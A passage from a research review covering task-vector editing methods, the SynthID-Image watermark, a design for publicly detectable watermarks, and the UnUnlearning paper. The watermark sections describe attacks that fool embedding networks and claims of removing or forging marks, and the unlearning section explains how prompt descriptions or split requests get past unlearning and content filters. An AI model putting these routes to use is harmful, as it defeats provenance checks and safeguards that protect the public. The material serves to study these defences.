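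The other follow-up, Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, deals with the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's other abilities. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2025 and lists Ortiz-Jiménez under Google DeepMind. Earlier research had found that a network's first layers detect general features, which many tasks share, while its last layers are more specialized. LiNeS therefore shrinks the changes to the first layers and leaves more of the changes to the last ones. It multiplies the change in layer ℓ of a network with L layers by

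λ(ℓ) = α + β × (ℓ − 1) / (L − 1)

In a five-layer network with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the multipliers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The method needs no further training, only a search for good values of α and β.

The researchers tested LiNeS on ViT-B/32 and the same eight tasks. Fine-tuning on one task raised average accuracy on that task from 48.3% to 90.5%, but reduced average accuracy on the other seven from 48.3% to 38.0%. After LiNeS, the model scored 90.3% on its own task and 48.0% on the others. Wang and colleagues also report a 3.1% improvement over plain task arithmetic when they used LiNeS to combine ViT-L/14 models for 20 image tasks.

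### Cheaper methods from other groups

Since 2025, other researchers have tried to get the benefits of linear fine-tuning without its drawbacks. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) do so with TaLoS, a method that fine-tunes only 1% to 10% of the weights. It picks the weights whose changes affect the model's output least. These are largely the same for every task, so an engineer can find them without seeing anyone else's data.

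On ViT-B/32, TaLoS reached 79.7% after addition, compared with 76.7% for linear fine-tuning, and the two were about equal at forgetting. A TaLoS training step took 0.16 seconds, compared with 0.70 for linear fine-tuning, and used less than half the memory. The paper's results on the language model T5-Large suggest that findings from CLIP may not carry over to language models. On T5-Large, linear fine-tuning scored 69.4% after addition, below the 75.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, while TaLoS scored 79.1%.

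*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) keeps the linear model and adds a penalty during training. Its method, TAK, penalizes changes that a task vector makes to the model's internal representation of other tasks' inputs. An earlier method needed the other tasks' data, but TAK needs only a compact statistical summary, which takes about four minutes to compute for all eight tasks. On ViT-B/32, TAK reached 86.0% accuracy after addition and reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 3.4%. These results still require the slower linearized model.

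Liu and colleagues propose OrthoReg, a penalty that needs less computation and pushes the columns of each layer's weight changes towards right angles with one another. Combined with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised ViT-B/32's accuracy after addition from 70.3% to 73.4%. The combined model's accuracy relative to the separate models rose much more, from 77.6% to 93.9%. Most of that larger gain seems to come from the separate models becoming less accurate. Judging from these figures, their average accuracy fell from about 91% to about 78%.

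Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, present DELTA, a method that trains a linear model and an ordinary one side by side. The ordinary model learns to do the task and to match the linear model's internal outputs. DELTA discards the linear model after training, so the result runs at normal speed. Training takes three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice the memory. The table gives the reported accuracies for ViT-B/32, in per cent.

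| Method | After addition | Unwanted task after subtraction | ImageNet after subtraction | Runs at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.5 | 20.4 | 60.5 | Yes |
| Linear fine-tuning | 78.9 | 9.3 | 60.5 | No |
| TaLoS | 77.9 | 18.4 | 61.1 | Yes |
| TAK | 86.1 | 2.8 | 61.5 | No |
| DELTA | 88.3 | 9.6 | 62.1 | Yes |

The TaLoS figures are worse than those Iurada and colleagues report in the TaLoS paper, especially for forgetting, where theirs is 11.0%. Small differences between methods therefore mean little when the results come from different papers. But DELTA beats ordinary fine-tuning by almost 15 points on task addition, which is too much to dismiss for that reason. This shows that a model does not have to be linear when it runs to gain most of what Ortiz-Jiménez and his co-authors achieved with linear fine-tuning. For forgetting, the linearized TAK is still well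 ahead.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classification tasks on fairly small models. Sommariva and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on Llama 3.2 1B, a chat model with about a billion weights. They trained one task vector for helpfulness and another for brevity, then varied how much of the second they added. A simplified version of DELTA offered nearly the same trade-offs between helpfulness and brevity as linear fine-tuning, without the extra computation needed to run a linearly fine-tuned model.

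## Watermarking and unlearning research at Google DeepMind

Apart from his continued work with EPFL on model editing and label noise, Ortiz-Jiménez's papers at Google DeepMind are about controlling what AI systems produce. Two deal with provenance, the origin of content, and one deals with unlearning. One of the three papers gives a mathematical proof, another describes a system that Google runs across its products, and another makes a conceptual argument without experiments.

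### Metadata, watermarks and stored summaries

A company can show where an image came from by attaching a signed record to the file. The main standard for such records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Anyone can check the signature, but the record is easy to lose because a screenshot copies the picture without it.

A watermark is embedded in an image's pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. Companies usually keep their detectors private because an attacker could use one to work out how to remove or fake the mark. A company can also store a compact summary of every image it generates and compare new images with the collection, but storage costs and false matches increase as the collection grows.

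Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, asked whether one watermark could combine the strengths of these methods. Jaiden Fairoze, a Berkeley researcher, did the work as an intern at Google DeepMind. The researchers wanted a watermark that leaves the image looking the same and has three further properties:

- Robustness means that the watermark survives ordinary changes to the image, such as compression. It does not cover deliberate attempts to remove the mark.
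- Unforgeability means that nobody can produce an image with Alice's mark unless they have Alice's secret key.
- Public detectability means that the detection method contains no secrets, so its owner can publish it and let anyone use it without limit.

Signed records are unforgeable and publicly detectable but not robust. Existing watermarks were robust but lacked at least one of the other two properties.

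### A watermark that anyone can check

The construction relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The signer computes a signature for a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the file. If the file changes at all, the signature no longer fits. This is a problem for watermarking, because hiding the signature in an image changes the image.

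Fairoze and colleagues began with a simple way around it. Each colour value in an image is a whole number from 0 to 255. Their program halves every value, rounds down, and signs the resulting list. It then stores the signature by making values odd or even. For example, 200 and 201 both become 100, so the program can use 200 to store a 0 and 201 to store a 1 without changing what it signed. No value changes by more than 1, which is too little to see. But compression alters many colour values and would destroy this watermark.

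The robust version signs an embedding instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes as a summary of an image, and similar-looking images should get similar lists. To mark an image x, the program takes three steps:

1. Compute the embedding e of the image.
2. Sign e with the secret key to get a signature σ.
3. Hide both σ and e in the image with an ordinary robust watermark, which gives the marked image x′.

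To check x′, a detector extracts σ and e and uses the public key to verify σ against e. It also computes an embedding e′ from x′ and tests whether e′ is similar to e. The image passes only if both tests succeed. Without the second test, someone could copy the hidden data from a marked image into any other image.

The researchers proved that this scheme has all the required properties if its parts work. The ordinary watermark must have room for the signature and the embedding, and the embedding must tolerate the small change that watermarking makes. The scheme then survives every edit that both the watermark and the embedding survive, and its failure rate is at most about the sum of theirs.

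The proof of unforgeability is by contradiction. If someone produced a fake that passed both tests, they would have either forged a signature or found a different image whose embedding matches a signed one. The proof assumes that both are infeasible, so producing such a fake is infeasible too.

The theorem therefore depends on parts that engineers still have to supply. Secure signatures already exist, but Fairoze and colleagues found that the embedding networks of the time were far too easy to fool. They tested the networks on matching pairs (a photograph and a heavily edited copy) and on pairs of unrelated photographs. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a network rates a matching pair as more similar than an unrelated pair. A perfect network scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

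The best versions of two networks, DINOv2 and SSCD, scored 0.990 and 0.986 on unaltered image pairs. The researchers then used a standard attack that slightly changes the images to make matching pairs score as less similar and unrelated pairs as more similar. With changes of at most 4 steps out of 255 in each colour value, SSCD's score fell to 0.057, meaning it rated unrelated pairs as more similar than matching pairs in almost every comparison.

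Ortiz-Jiménez studied the same weakness to tiny, deliberate changes in his doctoral work on robustness. It is especially serious for a public detector, because the attacker has the embedding network and can calculate which changes will fool it. Apple ran into the problem in 2021 with NeuralHash, an embedding network for recognising known child abuse images. Apple put the network on users' devices, and attackers soon found ways to make unrelated images match.

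In results from February 2025, DINOv2 resisted the attack noticeably better than the other networks, and the researchers found a weak correlation between a network's ordinary accuracy and its resistance. They suggest that better networks might eventually be secure enough. However, they used only a basic attack, and one tailored to DINOv2 would probably do more damage. A more secure embedding network would change the practical conclusion without affecting the proof.

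The limited capacity of watermarks is a smaller obstacle. A compact signature takes at least 384 bits at the usual level of security, while TrustMark, a publicly available watermark, could hold at most about 200. The watermark also needs room for the embedding. Fairoze and colleagues think engineers can solve this, for instance by hiding only a short reference in the image and keeping the rest in a database, though nobody could then check an image while the database was offline.

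### How SynthID-Image works

Google chose not to make the watermarks from its own system, SynthID, publicly detectable, and it keeps control of the detector. It announced SynthID in August 2023, five months before Ortiz-Jiménez joined, so he worked on a project others had started. Gowal and colleagues list him as one of nine core contributors in randomized order, so his fifth place in the author list does not indicate how much he contributed.

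SynthID-Image consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder adds a watermark to a finished image, leaving it nearly identical. The decoder scores any image for whether the watermark is present. Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with all its image generators, including future ones. Some other methods add the watermark during generation without any loss of quality, but they tie it to one generator.

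Google trains the encoder f and the decoder g together on this problem:

minimize the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is an image, τ is a random edit such as a crop or a blur, and ℓ is the loss for a wrong answer. The first term is large when the decoder fails to detect the watermark in an edited image, and the second is large when it detects a watermark that isn't there. The function d measures how different the watermarked image looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference allowed.

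The watermark can also carry a payload, a hidden string of bits that might identify the generator or the customer. A stronger mark survives more edits but is easier to see, and a longer payload is harder to recover from a mark of the same strength. Logos and nearly uniform images are especially hard to watermark because they have little detail to hide a signal in. Google can improve the overall balance between quality, robustness and payload by leaving some of these images unmarked.

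Invisibility was the hardest property to measure, because automatic scores missed small but obvious flaws. During development, team members compared original and watermarked images side by side and tried to pick the watermarked one. The team aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to guessing. The researchers showed outside raters one image at a time and asked them to look for visible flaws, since ordinary users rarely have the original for comparison.

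### Results for SynthID-O

The published results are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. It hides 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. The researchers tested detection on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with 30 kinds of edit, including rotation, noise, compression and added text. They set each method's detection threshold so that the method wrongly flagged an average of one in 1,000 unmarked images under the strongest edits.

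The table gives the percentage of marked images that each method detected. WAM and VideoSeal come from Meta, and StegaStamp is an older academic method. The table gives a range where tied scores made it impossible to calculate a single figure.

| Method | Payload in bits | Edits of random strength | Strongest edits | Strongest combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98 | 99.72 | 98.06 |
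| WAM | 32 | 90.62 | 83.37 | 55.96 |
| VideoSeal-1.0 | 256 | 88.75–88.87 | 76.74–76.89 | 31.00–31.38 |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 72.41–72.57 | 66.51–66.79 | 27.07–27.83 |

SynthID-O's biggest advantage was on combined edits, but it did not lead in every category. StegaStamp, for example, was slightly better on noise. In a study that collected 10,000 ratings per method, outside raters found the most visible flaws in StegaStamp's images and the fewest in SynthID-O's.

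Detecting the mark is easier than reading the payload. Under the strongest combined edits, SynthID-O recovered 89.46% of the bits correctly, or about 14 wrong bits out of 136. The researchers did not use error correction, which can repair some mistakes by storing information redundantly.

Google DeepMind chose the edits for this test of its own system, and it had developed SynthID with a wide range of edits in mind. This probably favours SynthID-O, though it alone would not easily explain a lead of 16 percentage points over the next best method. The test also covers only accidental damage, so it does not show how well the watermark withstands deliberate attempts to defeat it.

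PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that critics claim to have found ways to remove and forge the mark. Gowal and colleagues had already stated that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make important attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. As one precaution, they make each watermark depend on its image, so that a mark copied into another picture is less likely to work. Google can update the decoder at any time in response to new attacks, but it cannot change the marks in images already in circulation.

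### Adoption by Google and other companies

By October 2025, Google had used SynthID-Image to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. The wider SynthID family also covers audio and text. In May 2026, InfoQ (2026) put the total at over 100 billion images and videos. By October 2026, it was more than 180 billion, along with 240,000 years of audio (Constantin, 2026). The 2025 figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones because it counts video frames rather than videos. The two 2026 figures show an increase of about 80% in less than five months.

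Other companies have adopted SynthID. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began adding it to images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July. OpenAI uses SynthID alongside C2PA because C2PA's signed records can hold more information, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists NVIDIA and Kakao as partners whose content the detector can recognise, with Apple to follow. Since August 2026, the EU has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in machine-readable form, which gives companies a legal reason to use such tools.

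On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, having previously limited it to journalists, media professionals and researchers. This is still not public detectability as Fairoze and colleagues define it, because people send their files to Google instead of running the detector themselves. Google also bars bulk queries, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The restriction makes sense for a private detector, because an attacker who can test thousands of altered images can learn from the results. Gowal and colleagues name public detection with digital signatures as a goal for future work and cite Fairoze's paper. This would require a larger payload, since SynthID-O's 136 bits cannot hold even a 384-bit signature.

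A positive result from the detector does not show whether AI made the whole file or only edited it. A negative result is even less informative, because the file may come from a company that does not use SynthID, or someone may have removed the watermark.

### The argument against relying on unlearning

A watermark identifies content after a system has made it, while unlearning is meant to prevent unwanted content by removing the knowledge a model would need to produce it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning cannot work on its own for capable language models. Nine Google DeepMind researchers wrote the paper, with Ortiz-Jiménez listed fourth.

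Researchers originally developed unlearning for privacy. If a person asks a company to delete their data, exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one trained without those data. Approximate methods try to get close to that result with less computation. Developers later proposed unlearning for what the paper calls content regulation, which means making sure that a model cannot perform some forbidden task. "Regulation" here refers to a developer's control over its own model, not to law.

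The problem comes from in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in the prompt without changing its weights. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that knows a few simple features of animals. In their example, something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose the developer forbids any reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model must still retain the concepts "big" and "striped", because it needs them for zebras, and it still has the concept of a cat. A user can then write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would make the model worse at answering permitted questions about zebras.

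The researchers call this ununlearning. In simplified form, it occurs when

original model's answer to q ≈ unlearned model's answer to (description + q)

where q is a question about the forbidden subject and the description is text that the user adds to the prompt. Better unlearning methods would not solve the problem. The best possible result is a model that never saw the forbidden knowledge, and a user can describe a tiger to that model too. The same reasoning applies to forgetting by subtracting a task vector, even if the subtraction left no trace of the task in the weights.

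Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which blocks certain questions and answers while people use the model. They acknowledge that filters have limits too, because whether a question is harmful can depend on context, and a user can split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless. Developers could instead train a model to refuse certain subjects, but they would have to anticipate every harmful use, and a refusal can reveal which information is dangerous.

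The paper reports no experiment. The tiger example shows how a removed concept can return, but not how often this would work in a real model or how much a user would have to explain. The user in the example already knows what a tiger is. Someone who lacks the forbidden knowledge may be unable to describe it, so unlearning could still make misuse harder for that person. The researchers describe a more worrying case, in which a user supplies one small, harmless fact and the model infers the dangerous conclusion. They ask who would be responsible, but leave the question open.

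The argument also does not cover the use of unlearning for privacy. A person who asks a company to delete their data wants the trained model to stop depending on that data. Exact unlearning achieves this even if somebody later types the same information into a prompt.

Ortiz-Jiménez co-wrote both papers, which argue that no single technical measure is enough to control AI content. Shumailov and colleagues want filtering in addition to unlearning. Gowal and colleagues want companies and governments to jointly adopt a wider set of tools that includes watermarking and C2PA.
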